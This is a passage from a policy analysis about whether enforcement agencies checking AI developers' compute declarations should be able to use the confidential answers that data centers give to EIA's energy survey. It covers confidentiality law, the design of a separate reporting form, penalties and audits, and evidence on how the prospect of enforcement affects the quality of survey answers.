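The most recent move toward sharing was Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, which President Trump issued on 20 March 2025. It told agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records and data so that they could find waste, fraud and abuse. The reasoning, which resembled Smith's in 1942, was that barriers between agencies cause duplication and make fraud harder to detect. Agencies had 30 days to rescind or modify guidance that impeded sharing and to report to the White House budget office on regulations that did the same.

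The order does not open CIPSEA data to enforcers. Trump's instructions apply only "to the maximum extent consistent with law", and a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order. An enforcement official might cite the order to speed up a request for responses to one of EIA's other forms, though federal agencies could already obtain those for official use.

### Changing the law for future answers

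Congress can open future surveys to enforcers. It could exclude Form EIA-872 from CIPSEA, or keep the form under the act and add an exception for checking compute declarations. With an exception, Congress would have to name the agencies that could request the data and decide whether they needed a judge's approval. It might also borrow EIA's conditions from the *Shell* case, especially the ten days' notice, which would give a company time to object.

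EIA would then have to change its promise before companies answered the next survey, because it could not honestly print "statistical purposes only" on a form that an AI regulator was allowed to read. The National Center for Education Statistics deals with its own exception by promising not to disclose answers for other purposes "except as required by law". That wording is accurate, but a respondent is unlikely to guess from it that a prosecutor could obtain the form.

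### Opening answers already given

The case is harder if companies answer in 2027 under the CIPSEA pledge and Congress decides in 2028 that enforcers should have those answers. One Congress cannot bind the next, so CIPSEA alone would not stop Congress from doing this. But the new law would have to state clearly that it covers answers already given. Courts otherwise presume that a law does not attach new legal consequences to past events, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994).

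In 1942 Congress passed one law that covered data the government already held and another that covered only data collected later. The March act applied to census reports "now or hereafter in the possession" of the Commerce Department, which plainly included answers people had already given. The Federal Reports Act, passed in December, let the budget director order agencies to share information, but only information they obtained after the act became law. If Congress wanted enforcers to use the 2027 survey answers, it would copy the March wording.

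Companies could then challenge the change under the Constitution as an ex post facto law, meaning one that punishes people under rules made after they acted. If making a false compute declaration was already illegal, a law that only gave prosecutors another document to prove it would probably survive. The ban on ex post facto laws mainly covers new crimes, harsher penalties and lower standards of proof. In *Thompson v. Missouri* (1898), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use handwriting samples that had been inadmissible when the crime took place. A corporation also could not claim the right against self-incrimination, because that right belongs only to individuals.

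A claim for compensation looks more promising. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court considered research data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency to get pesticides approved. For data submitted between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed that the agency would keep trade secrets confidential. The Court held that Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee. It also held that if the agency later disclosed those secrets or used them to help a competitor, that could be a taking of Monsanto's property, for which the government would have to pay.

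A data-center operator could point out that CIPSEA contains an even broader guarantee. But Monsanto's secrets would have lost their value if its rivals could use them. A company's electricity figures would keep most of their commercial value if an enforcement agency read them and told nobody, which was roughly Judge Stapleton's point in *Shell*. The operator would have a better claim if the figures came out at a public trial, but even then, *Monsanto* suggests that a court would award money afterwards rather than block the disclosure.

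Companies might also argue that the pledge is a contract. That argument would be difficult to make about a mandatory survey, because a company that has to answer anyway gives EIA nothing in exchange for the promise. Companies in this year's voluntary pilots could make it more plausibly if their questionnaires carried the pledge. They could say that they gave EIA information it could not otherwise have had, and that they did so in exchange for confidentiality. A court might still decide that EIA was only describing the law as it then stood.

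None of these objections seems strong enough to stop a Congress determined to open past answers. The more reliable protection has been political. Anderson and Seltzer observe that administration officials and the courts have often had little sympathy for statistical confidentiality, while Congress has usually defended it once a dispute became public. The exceptions of 1942 and 2001 were single provisions in long bills that Congress passed soon after an attack.

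## The case for a separate collection, and what it would require

Congress could avoid the dispute over broken confidentiality promises by leaving Form EIA-872 unchanged and creating a second form, on which companies are told from the start that an enforcement agency will use their answers. Ed Goldfield of the Census Bureau gave Federal Trade Commission staff much the same advice in the 1950s.

As the staff objected, companies would still answer the second form more guardedly than a confidential survey. But an official who doubted a declaration could lawfully compare it with the company's answer on the form, demand the meter records behind that answer and show them to a judge. Whether that makes up for the lost candor depends largely on how well the official's agency audits the answers.

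Nobody appears to have drafted such a form for compute declarations, although existing laws and bills contain most of the parts.

### A law that compels the answers

EIA can already demand energy data from large consumers under the Federal Energy Administration Act. It could probably use that power to ask a data center about its electricity use, on-site generators and cooling. Chip counts are harder to justify as energy information, though EIA could argue that the chips determine how much power a site needs. The number of operations in a training run has even less to do with energy, and Congress has not told EIA to help regulate AI.

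Congress sometimes gives EIA an extra power for a particular subject. For example, a provision on the mix of power plants behind customers' electricity (published on govinfo) lets EIA's administrator require more information from each company that supplies customers with power, "in a manner designed to protect confidential information". Congress could write a similar provision for data centers.

In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting quarterly reports on computing under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defense. That law is better suited to collecting data on chip clusters than EIA's statutes are. But most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and a company could object that checking declarations under an AI safety law has little to do with military supply.

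A new AI statute would be safer, and it would let Congress design the energy form to match the declaration. Form EIA-872 would produce one annual figure per site. The new form could collect figures for the electricity a developer used at each site where it trained a model, during the weeks of training. In a colocation building, the statute could require both the landlord and the tenant to respond.

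Congress would also have to decide who must file. The U.S. Senate (2026) draft that Senator Mark Warner's office posted in July covers data centers with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, including commercial sites that share space with a federal data center. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) uses the same threshold for annual reports to the states. This threshold would exempt small operators, but a developer could avoid it by splitting a 60-megawatt training run among three 20-megawatt sites. For compute declarations, the duty to file should therefore depend on the total size of the run across all sites.

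### Telling companies before they answer

CIPSEA lets a statistical agency collect information for enforcement if another law authorizes it. Under section 3572, the agency must clearly distinguish this information from its statistical data and tell the public, before collecting it, that the answers could be used for nonstatistical purposes.

If EIA collected answers in 2028 and announced in 2029 that enforcers could read survey answers, the announcement would cover only those collected after it.

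The act does not specify what "clearly distinguish" means in practice. A separate form with its own number, website and database would surely be enough. Putting both sets of questions on one form, with a shaded box around those for enforcement, would be much riskier. A company might enter the same 400,000 megawatt-hours in both places, and an analyst could send the protected copy to the enforcement agency by mistake. If the two purposes shared a single question, CIPSEA could not protect the answer.

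The notice should also say that officials may use the responses to check AI developers' declarations. EIA's weaker confidentiality statement mentions regulatory and law enforcement uses in general terms, which is probably enough legally, but a data-center manager who read "regulatory purposes" on an energy form would likely think of energy rules.

The rule in section 3572 applies only to statistical agencies. If a regulator ran the collection, the Paperwork Reduction Act would still require the regulator to explain why it wanted the information and how it would use it.

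### Paperwork clearance and duplicate questions

The collection would need OMB's approval even if only eight developers had to file, because OMB's rules presume that a form sent to all or most of an industry goes to at least ten persons, the threshold for requiring approval. An official who is already investigating one company can generally demand its records without this approval.

Clearance normally involves two rounds of public comment. To renew its ten electric power surveys, EIA published a first notice in the Federal Register in August 2025 and took comments until 27 October. The second notice appeared on 23 March 2026, with comments due by 22 April, according to PolicyRisk's *EIA Extends Electric Power Surveys for Another Three Years* (2026). The two rounds took almost eight months, even though the surveys already existed and had changed little. A new form that AI companies opposed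 could easily take longer to clear.

Rushing a survey is risky. In early 2024, OMB gave EIA emergency approval to survey cryptocurrency miners without the usual comment period. The mining company Riot Platforms and a trade group called the Texas Blockchain Council sued. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, and EIA agreed to drop it, destroy the answers it had received and start again with a normal notice. The risk would be greater for an enforcement agency, because the Paperwork Reduction Act protects people from penalties for ignoring a form that lacks a valid OMB control number.

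In the 2025 notice, EIA asked the public whether the agency needed the information, whether it had estimated the burden correctly, and how it could improve the data or make the forms easier to complete. A data-center operator commenting on the new form could object that EIA already asks for its electricity use and that it shouldn't have to report the figure again.

The Paperwork Reduction Act allows an enforcement agency to ask for the same figure again if it needs it. The Act requires an agency to certify that its questions do not unnecessarily duplicate information "reasonably accessible" to it, and CIPSEA makes the survey answers inaccessible to an enforcement agency. The argument would be harder to make if EIA ran both collections, since it would be asking for a number already in its files. EIA could reply that it may not use that number for enforcement. OMB would probably agree, because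 otherwise CIPSEA would prevent EIA from ever collecting a figure for regulation once it had asked for the same figure in a survey.

The agency would still have to keep the burden down. If 200 sites spent 20 hours each on the form, at the hourly rate EIA used in its November notice, the cost would be

200 × 20 × $94.94 = $379,760 a year

That is about a third of the estimated cost of Form EIA-872. Using the same definitions on both forms would further reduce the cost of the separate collection, because an operator could calculate its total electricity use once and report the same figure on both. Anyone can propose definitions that would suit both purposes to EIA during the current comment period.

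### Who may see the answers

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority, and FOIA exempts business secrets from disclosure. Neither law would reliably keep the answers from other agencies, so Congress would have to list who may receive them.

Bills on data centers differ widely in who could see the data collected. The Clean Cloud Act would have the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publish figures for individual sites, according to congress.wiki's *Clean Cloud Act of 2025* (2025). Another U.S. Senate draft, posted by Senator Richard Durbin's office, would give affected local governments copies of companies' reports on request. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026* (2026), would instead have the Department of Energy collect confidential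 data from data centers, according to PolicyRisk's summary.

It seems better not to publish the responses and to share them only with the enforcement agency, the Justice Department if a case goes to court, and EIA for statistics. Publication would let researchers and journalists look for inconsistencies that officials had missed, but responses detailed enough to check a declaration would also show competitors when a developer trained its models and at roughly what scale. The ten days' notice from the *Shell* case would suit this form too.

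The list of permitted recipients could not be completely closed if EIA held the answers, because the U.S. Code requires EIA to promptly give any energy information it holds to a congressional committee that asks for it. The information then becomes the committee's property, and only the committee's rules, those of the House or Senate, and other law limit what it may disclose. CIPSEA overrides this requirement for the surveys it protects, but not for a form intended for enforcement. Unless the new statute changed the requirement, EIA would have to warn companies that a committee could obtain their answers.

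A clear warning would also protect the government against claims for compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court treated research data submitted after 1978 differently from earlier data, because by then Congress had said how the EPA could use and disclose such data. Monsanto knew these conditions when it submitted the later data, so it could not reasonably expect more secrecy than the law offered. The Court stressed that Monsanto had chosen to submit the data in return for permission to sell pesticides. The Court's reasoning applies more clearly to a developer that files the form to get a license than to one that is required to report.

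### Penalties and audits

The general law against false statements, which EIA cites in its instructions for Form EIA-861, would cover the new form too. Because that law punishes only lies, Congress would probably add civil fines for careless or late answers.

The size of the fine should depend on how often the agency catches false answers. If a company gains G by understating its computation, the agency audits a share a of all filings, and an audit detects a share d of the false ones, then a fine F makes lying unprofitable on average only if

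a × d × F > G

If the agency audited a quarter of filings and detected 80 percent of the false ones it audited, a company that filed falsely would have a 20 percent chance of being caught. To deter a company that could save $50 million by falsely reporting that it was below a threshold, the fine would have to exceed $250 million. At Representative Vindman's proposed maximum of $1 million a day, a fine would take more than eight months to reach that amount. Daily fines work better against late filing, because they stop growing when the company files.

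The calculation leaves out damage to a company's reputation and the risk of prison for its executives, so a smaller fine might be enough. But it still shows why an agency without auditors could not rely on large penalties.

Auditors would need the records behind the answers. The statute should make companies keep electricity bills, detailed meter readings and server inventories for several years, and allow inspectors to visit the sites. It should also let auditors get records directly from utilities and landlords, because a dishonest developer could alter its own.

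### Who should run the collection

EIA could help with a separate collection because it knows how to write questions about electricity and already runs large surveys without the CIPSEA pledge. None of its electric power surveys was among the eleven that carried the pledge in 2018. The electric power surveys now take respondents about 251,000 hours a year, roughly 20 times EIA's estimate for Form EIA-872. Companies evidently tolerate a statistical agency that also collects information for nonstatistical uses.

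But EIA doesn't normally design those forms to catch respondents lying to someone else. If it ran the new collection, an operator would receive two EIA forms a year with many of the same questions. EIA would promise on one that nobody could use the answers against the company, and state on the other that an enforcement agency planned to do so. Even if EIA kept them strictly apart, a cautious lawyer might tell the client to treat both as evidence. EIA would be risking the confidential survey, which it has not yet run.

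Another part of the Department of Energy could run the collection. Congress transferred most of the old Federal Energy Administration's powers to the energy secretary. The secretary must delegate the powers to collect energy data to EIA's administrator, but may keep the right to use them too. The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026), which Senator Hawley's office posted in February, shows what such a collection could look like. Owners of existing data centers that draw power from the grid would have to ask the energy secretary for a "Zero Rate Effect Certificate". The secretary would study how the costs of supplying each site were allocated and how much the site contributed to peak demand. This purpose is nonstatistical because the department would use a site's figures to make a decision about that site. However, many respondents would not distinguish between EIA and another office in the same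 department.

The EPA is a model of an enforcement agency that collects its own information. The Congressional Research Service notes that five senators and three representatives urged the EPA in 2023 to require disclosures under section 114 of the Clean Air Act, which the agency uses to demand information from polluters. Under the Clean Cloud Act, the EPA would run an annual reporting program with EIA's help and charge fees based on the emissions from each site's electricity. States could do something similar. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* lists bills in several states, including a Pennsylvania bill under which annual energy and water reports would go to the state's environmental regulator.

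The agency that receives compute declarations should also run the energy form. It would have to hire or borrow people who understand meters and cooling systems, but it would know which training runs it wanted to check, and companies would not mistake it for a statistical agency. EIA could help it write the definitions without handling any of the answers.

### Data can go to EIA but not back

A separate collection could also improve EIA's statistics. Section 3581 of title 44, which Congress passed together with the re-enacted CIPSEA, generally requires agencies to make available the data that statistical agencies request for building evidence. An older provision gives EIA access to energy information held by any federal agency.

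The older provision has two exceptions. The other agency must refuse if a law expressly prohibits the disclosure, and it may refuse if it decides that sharing would significantly impair its own work. An enforcement agency in the middle of an investigation could use the second exception. EIA would then have to seek the information from the company or another suitable source, and explain why it was asking.

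The enforcement agency could send its data to EIA and keep using its own copy. EIA could use the data to fill gaps when a site failed to answer the survey, or to run the kind of statistical audit described earlier. It could also drop a question from Form EIA-872 for sites that had answered the same question on the enforcement form. That would save companies some work, but it would replace candid answers with ones that lawyers had probably checked. EIA would do better to keep the question and use the enforcement data as a check.

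The check might reveal a discrepancy that EIA could not report. If an operator told EIA that a site used 400,000 megawatt-hours and told the enforcement agency 200,000, an EIA analyst could ask the operator about its survey answer but could not alert the enforcement agency. A dishonest operator might then realize that the figures didn't match and amend its filing with the enforcement agency before an auditor arrived. The enforcement agency could reduce this risk by sending its data to EIA only after finishing its audits for the year.

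### EIA's list of data centers

EIA needs a list of data centers to run the survey, and an enforcement agency would need one too. Whether EIA could share its list depends on where each entry came from.

CIPSEA would not make a site's name and address secret if EIA took them from a building permit or a company's website. EIA might be able to give such entries to another agency, although a list bought from a private firm could come with contractual limits. But companies may report on their survey forms that a site has closed or that its capacity is below 1 megawatt. EIA would then correct the list, and the corrected version would reveal survey answers. Even removing a name could show that a site had reported less than 1 megawatt.

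EIA could save a copy of the list before sending out the first survey and share only that version, but it would soon be out of date because companies are building data centers quickly. The enforcement agency could more simply compile its own list from permits, utility records and commercial databases. The Congressional Research Service says private firms already maintain data sets on data centers. The agency could then lawfully share its list with EIA, which might help EIA find sites it had missed.

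### Form EIA-861 and the 2026 act

Congress has just expanded one of EIA's nonstatistical collections. Section 2114 of the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), the substitute text that Senator Shelley Moore Capito and three colleagues offered, is titled "Collection of data on computational load entities". This appears to be the provision that, according to press reports, adds computing loads to Form EIA-861.

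The act is mainly an overhaul of federal permitting for energy and infrastructure, according to Patel (2026) in *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*. EIA has had almost no time to redesign the form since the president signed the act.

Form EIA-861 covers utilities' sales, their power lines and generation, and their programs for reducing demand. About 1,700 companies file the full version each year. A similar number of small utilities file a short version and complete the full one only every eight years. EIA will need to ensure that a small rural utility with one very large new customer isn't missed because it files the short form.

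The companies that file Form EIA-861 sell electricity, and most have little reason to hide a customer's computation, so their figures are a useful independent check on a data center's own report. But a utility's total for computing customers would usually combine several sites and would miss electricity that a data center generated for itself.

An enforcement agency could compare the total with its own forms. If a utility sold 3,000 gigawatt-hours to computing customers and five large sites reported buying 2,600 from it, the agency would have to explain a gap of 400. Smaller sites with a combined demand of 20 megawatts could account for at most 175 gigawatt-hours, even if they ran at full power all year. The remaining gap of at least 225 would give the agency good reason to check all five sites' bills, though it would not know which of them had reported too little or whether the utility had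 made a mistake.

This works only if utilities classify their customers consistently, and the act may give customers a reason to object to being classified as data centers. As introduced in the Senate, the bill would make utilities charge data centers more for transmission. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs under the bill, $35 billion more than under current policy. If a similar charge applies to every customer classified as a data center, a company with servers inside a factory or office complex will want a different classification.

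Whether the new figures will be confidential is still unsettled. If EIA publishes them, as it does utilities' other answers on the form, an enforcement agency can use them without asking permission.

### The European reporting scheme

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive has required data centers to report their energy use since 2024. The rules apply to sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand, half the threshold EIA has proposed, and exempt those that serve only defense or civil protection. Operators report each year on their total electricity use, the electricity used by IT equipment, water use, waste heat, and server and storage capacity.

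The reports go into a European database, either directly or through national governments. The European Commission publishes national and EU-wide totals but keeps figures for individual sites confidential, so European officials can see much more than the public can.

The scheme has some of the same gaps as EIA's survey when used to check compute declarations. It produces annual figures for buildings, while the EU's AI Act requires developers to document the energy consumption of particular models. Neither law requires a form listing which sites trained which model. The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on these models, so it could ask a developer for that information. It appears unsettled whether the Commission could also use a site's confidential energy report against the developer, because the EU designed that reporting to improve energy efficiency. A new American form should include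 a question about which sites trained which model from the start.

### A proposal to separate training from inference

In June 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, published Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, which argues that Congress should fund EIA to run a mandatory data-center survey. The survey would collect information closer to what an AI regulator would want. Companies would report electricity use separately for IT equipment, cooling and power delivery. AI data centers would also distinguish between training models and running finished models to answer users' prompts (inference).

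Her reasons concern the electricity system. During training, a site's demand can jump or fall in less than a second, for instance when the training run pauses to save its progress. Demand from inference is steadier, though it rises and falls with users' activity. Grid operators need to know which kind of load they are connecting to keep enough power in reserve.

Companies publish very little of this information. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of 13 major AI data center operators, which found that only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately from the rest of the company's.

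She acknowledges that companies worry about secrecy and suggests that EIA anonymize and combine their answers before publishing them. If EIA collected the answers under CIPSEA, an enforcement agency that wanted the split between training and inference would have to ask companies for it on its own form.

The question would also need a more precise definition of training. Maksimov describes training as developing and fine-tuning models, and inference as generating outputs for users. But developers now train many models by having them generate large numbers of practice answers and rewarding the good ones, which is part of training but resembles inference. If a site used 180,000 megawatt-hours for other training, 60,000 for generating practice answers and 160,000 for serving users, its operator could in good faith report either 180,000 or 240,000 for training. An enforcement form would have to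 define training to include generating practice answers, and the declaration would have to use the same definition.

Maksimov proposes a second channel through the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. Large power users don't have to follow those standards. If federal energy regulators and NERC extended the standards to data centers, operators would have to provide real-time and day-ahead consumption profiles, along with technical models of how their sites behave. Unlike an annual total, those records could show when a site was training an AI model.

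NERC is not a statistical agency, so CIPSEA would not cover records that NERC or grid operators collected for reliability. An AI regulator might still have trouble getting these records, because other confidentiality rules would apply. Data center operators would have good reason to object if a program meant to prevent blackouts became a source of evidence about their models. If Congress wants AI enforcers to use these records, it should say so before NERC begins collecting them.

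### A model notice to respondents

The notice below is for an invented agency, the AI Compute Office, which checks compute declarations under an invented law, the AI Compute Act. In this example, the office runs the collection itself and the act limits who may receive the answers.

> The AI Compute Office uses this form to check compute declarations. We may use your answers to investigate you, fine you or ask the Justice Department to prosecute you. The AI Compute Act requires you to answer. We may fine you if you answer late or carelessly, and knowingly giving a false answer is a federal crime. This is not a statistical survey. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) runs a separate survey of data centers, Form EIA-872, and its confidentiality pledge does not cover anything you write here. EIA may not show us your answers to that survey without your consent, so please do not attach a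 copy. We will share your answers to this form with EIA, which may use them only for statistics, and with the Justice Department if it needs them for a case about your declaration. We will give you ten days' notice before we share them with the Justice Department, unless a judge tells us not to. A court or a committee of Congress may also order us to hand them over. We do not publish answers from individual companies, but your answers may become public if we use them in court. Please mark any trade secrets. If someone asks for them under the Freedom of Information Act, we will give you a chance to object before we decide. In court, we will ask the judge to seal them, but the judge may refuse. Keep your electricity bills, meter readings and server records for five years, because we may inspect them. We expect the form to take 20 hours. You do not have to complete it unless it shows a valid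 control number from the Office of Management and Budget.

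## Does the prospect of enforcement make survey answers worse?

The dispute over Form EIA-872 depends partly on whether companies would give worse answers if enforcement agencies could read them. People who want to keep survey answers out of enforcement think companies would. Their opponents think the answers would be only slightly worse, or that audits would make up for the difference.

Answers can get worse in three ways. If a site used 400,000 megawatt-hours last year, its operator may refuse to answer, answer vaguely (for example, with a rough figure for a whole campus), or deliberately report 200,000. EIA notices a refusal at once and can often spot a vague answer, but it can't tell a false figure from a true one until someone compares the figure with a meter reading. Most of the evidence is therefore about refusal, although lying matters most to an official checking a compute declaration.

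### Experiments on confidentiality promises

The Census Bureau ran the most direct test of this question for a National Research Council panel, which published the results in *Privacy and Confidentiality as Factors in Survey Response* (1979). Interviewers promised some households permanent confidentiality and told others that the bureau might give their answers to other agencies and the public. In the first group, 1.8 percent refused, compared with 2.8 percent in the second.

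Survey researcher Eleanor Singer and two colleagues later pooled the results of many such experiments in *Confidentiality assurances and response*. They found no support for the general idea that stronger assurances improve response. Assurances did have a small but statistically significant benefit when the questions were sensitive, and this effect remained after the researchers allowed for other differences between the studies.

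Strong promises of confidentiality can backfire. Singer and other colleagues found in 1992 that very elaborate assurances made people more apprehensive, presumably because they wondered why they needed so much protection.

Describing the harm that disclosure could cause seems to deter survey respondents more than mentioning the risk of disclosure. In *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, Couper, Singer and colleagues asked people online whether they would take part in imaginary surveys, then mailed out a real survey and counted who answered. Under normal conditions, information about the risk of disclosure changed neither stated willingness nor actual participation. When the researchers described the possible harm, willingness fell. EIA's weaker confidentiality statement, which mentions regulatory and law enforcement uses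 in general terms, is closer to the risk information than to a description of harm such as "we may fine you."

The Census Bureau also studied a sensitive question in 2018 and 2019, when the Trump administration wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The bureau's economists estimated that the question would lower self-response by 5.8 percentage points more in households that might include a noncitizen than in other households. The bureau then ran a randomized test with about 480,000 households, half of which received a form with the question. Overall response was about the same in both halves, though it was slightly lower with the question in some areas with many noncitizen or Hispanic residents.

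The bureau's work on citizenship also produced rare evidence of false answers. Roughly 30 percent of the people listed as noncitizens in government records appeared as citizens in the American Community Survey, the bureau's large yearly household survey. Some of the records were probably out of date. But the law strictly protects answers to the survey, so it seems that a promise of confidentiality doesn't always persuade frightened people to tell the truth.

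All of these studies concern households. A company might react more strongly to a change in the pledge, because its lawyers, unlike most households, will read the wording. It might also find lying riskier, because its engineers, accountants and utility know roughly how much electricity it used. An effect of one percentage point among households is therefore a poor guide to what the ten largest data-center operators would do.

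### Legal duty and response by businesses

Evidence about businesses is easier to find for mandatory and voluntary surveys than for pledges. EIA's Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey (CBECS) has a voluntary part for people who own or manage buildings and a mandatory part for the buildings' energy suppliers. EIA reports that more than 90 percent of both the electricity and the natural gas suppliers answered in the 2018 round. They had to look up records for 11,792 cases covering 6,436 buildings.

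The legal duty probably helped, but suppliers also find these questions easy. They already have the figures in their billing systems, many of them file other EIA forms, and the figures are about their customers rather than themselves.

Better-controlled evidence again comes from households. When the Census Bureau told households in 2003 that the American Community Survey was voluntary, mail response fell by more than 20 percentage points, compared with a one-point difference in the confidentiality experiment. If companies behave at all similarly, EIA's decision whether to make Form EIA-872 mandatory will affect the number of responses much more than the wording of its confidentiality pledge will.

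### EIA's pilots

EIA first tried to survey data centers as part of the voluntary 2018 buildings survey. It approached 50 sites, and 9 of them, or 18 percent, answered. With such a small sample, the true response rate among similar sites could plausibly have been anywhere from 10 to 31 percent.

The buildings survey carried the CIPSEA confidentiality pledge in 2018. EIA probably made the same promise to the 50 data centers in its pilot, in which case the law barred enforcement agencies from seeing their answers. Even so, 41 of them didn't respond. The pledge may have helped, since even fewer might have answered without it, but it isn't enough to get most data centers to respond.

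EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) lists industry cooperation and a "high-quality frame", meaning a complete and accurate list of the sites, as the two requirements for publishing valid statistics on data centers. The second requirement has nothing to do with confidentiality, because an operator that never received the form had no chance to refuse it.

Nine forms are too few to measure how accurately data centers answer. EIA had tested its questions about servers, floor area and heating beforehand, but the 20 participants represented hospitals, offices, hotels, schools, restaurants and warehouses. The tests could show whether a hospital manager understood a question about the server room, but not whether the operator of a 100-megawatt site would be willing to say how many servers it had.

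The 2026 pilots should eventually provide more evidence. EIA asked for responses to the first round by May, but Voltgrid News had found no published results by 28 November.

Even a published response rate would be hard to interpret. Because EIA asked each company about "at least one" site, a company with several may have been able to choose the one it minded least. The political context also changed while answers were still coming in. On 15 April, Senator Warren's office (2026) publicized EIA's plan for a mandatory survey as a way to hold companies to account. A low response rate could therefore reflect fear of enforcement, or just that companies were busy.

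Companies can also refuse by going to court, as cryptocurrency miners did in 2024 over a federal energy survey. Kearney reported for Reuters that the plaintiffs called the survey rushed and invasive. A confidentiality pledge would not have addressed the objection that it was rushed.

### Data centers in Texas

The best recent evidence on data centers comes from Texas, where the Water Development Board runs a mandatory annual survey of water use. In 2020 the board surveyed one data center, which responded (Hunt 2026, *Texas asked data centers to report their water use*). In 2024 it sent about 70 surveys, and 18 companies responded (KSST Radio 2025). By the latest round, the board had 341 data centers on its list. The table compares these results with EIA's.

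| Survey | Duty to answer | Approached | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA data-center pilot, 2018 | Voluntary | 50 | 9 (18%) |
| EIA survey of energy suppliers, 2018 | Mandatory | Suppliers of the sampled buildings | More than 90% |
| Texas water survey, 2024 | Mandatory | About 70 | 18 (about 26%) |
| Texas water survey, latest round, by June 2026 | Mandatory | 341 | 17% |
| Same round, by 26 August 2026 | Mandatory | 341 | About 100 (30%) |

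In Texas, failing to respond is a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $500, but the board doesn't enforce it, according to Texas Public Radio's *Most data centers won't share data about water use with Texas lawmakers* (2026). Local prosecutors would have to bring a case. The response rate nearly doubled over the summer, after legislators criticized the industry at a hearing and the board sent reminders and direct messages. Whether a mandatory Form EIA-872 would produce near-complete answers may therefore depend on who pursues the companies that ignore it.

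The state also ran a voluntary survey, in which the Public Utility Commission and the water board asked operators about their water use, electricity demand, cooling and on-site power (Martinez, 2026, *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*). By late June, 28 companies had answered for 92 facilities. The agencies reopened the survey for ten days in July and ended up with 155 respondents, according to Inside Climate News' *There’s No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*. About three-quarters of the respondents, or roughly 116, were data centers. That is slightly more than the mandatory survey produced, but the voluntary survey also covered sites still being planned.

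Confidentiality was part of the problem. The commission's executive director, Connie Corona, told a state Senate committee that a significant number of operators worried about it. Senator Charles Perry replied that there would be no confidentiality on water use. But officials had no reliable mailing list, and couldn't tell whether operators were ignoring the survey or had never received it. Corona gave no number, so we can't know how many more operators would have responded if they had been given a better confidentiality pledge.

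The voluntary survey may also contain vague or partial answers. Roughly 100 of the 155 respondents were already operating, but the commission had usable data from only 57 when it compared how much water different cooling systems used per megawatt-hour. Some operators may have had no separate meter, and others may have preferred not to say.

Refusals did less damage than the response rates suggest, because the board had other sources. Temple McKinnon, who directs its water supply planning, used the term "forensic accounting" for estimating the missing figures from cities' water sales, earlier reports and commercial databases. EIA could similarly use utilities' sales to fill gaps in the electricity figures, but it would have no such substitute for a missing count of servers.

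Texas is now trying a survey that puts more pressure on companies to respond. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, is auditing data centers on the governor's orders during a pause on new grid connections, and planned to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). The audit includes a survey of more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). Developers waiting for a connection have a strong reason to reply. If most of them do, the audit will show that companies answer when something valuable depends on it, but ERCOT will have to check the figures to learn whether they answered truthfully.

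### Companies that report to regulators

Companies regularly give regulators figures that could get them fined. Taxes and pollution limits rely on such figures and still work, so the prospect of enforcement doesn't always ruin answers. Two large experiments suggest that the quality of the figures depends on how well someone checks them.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Each plant normally chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less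 likely to falsely report that a plant complied with the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011) describes an experiment that Henrik Kleven and colleagues ran with the Danish tax authority on a sample of more than 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a random half. It found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks had also reported, but a substantial amount on income that only the taxpayer had reported. The next year it sent some people letters threatening an audit, and the prospect of enforcement made their answers better, since they reported more of the second kind of income.

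However, neither experiment included a confidential survey for comparison. Danish taxpayers always knew that the tax authority would read their returns. Those threatened with an audit reported more honestly than those who were not, but perhaps less honestly than they would have to a statistician who could not disclose their answers.

Still, the Danish results suggest which of EIA's questions enforcement would affect most. A site's grid purchases resemble wages in that a third party, the utility, also records them. An operator that expected a check would gain little by misreporting that figure, so enforcement would probably not make it much less accurate and might make it more so. The number of servers, the output of a generator behind the meter and the share of electricity used for training are more like income that only the taxpayer reports. An operator could distort those answers with little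 risk unless auditors visited the site. An enforcement official would also find those answers the most useful for checking a compute declaration.

The claim that enforcement would make survey answers worse is therefore fairly weak for annual electricity purchases under a mandatory survey and much stronger for details of hardware and workloads. Both judgments are inferred from evidence about taxpayers and polluters.

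### A study of data-center operators

When it launches the survey, EIA could test whether the prospect of enforcement makes answers worse by randomly dividing data-center companies into two groups and sending both the same mandatory questions. One group's form would carry the CIPSEA pledge, and the other's would carry EIA's weaker statement, with a plain warning that enforcement agencies might use the answers. EIA could give that warning truthfully because the energy laws of the 1970s already allow such use for forms without the pledge.

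EIA would then get each site's electricity use from its utility, as it does for commercial buildings, and compare the two groups on three measures:

- **Refusal:** the share of companies that did not answer after the usual reminders.
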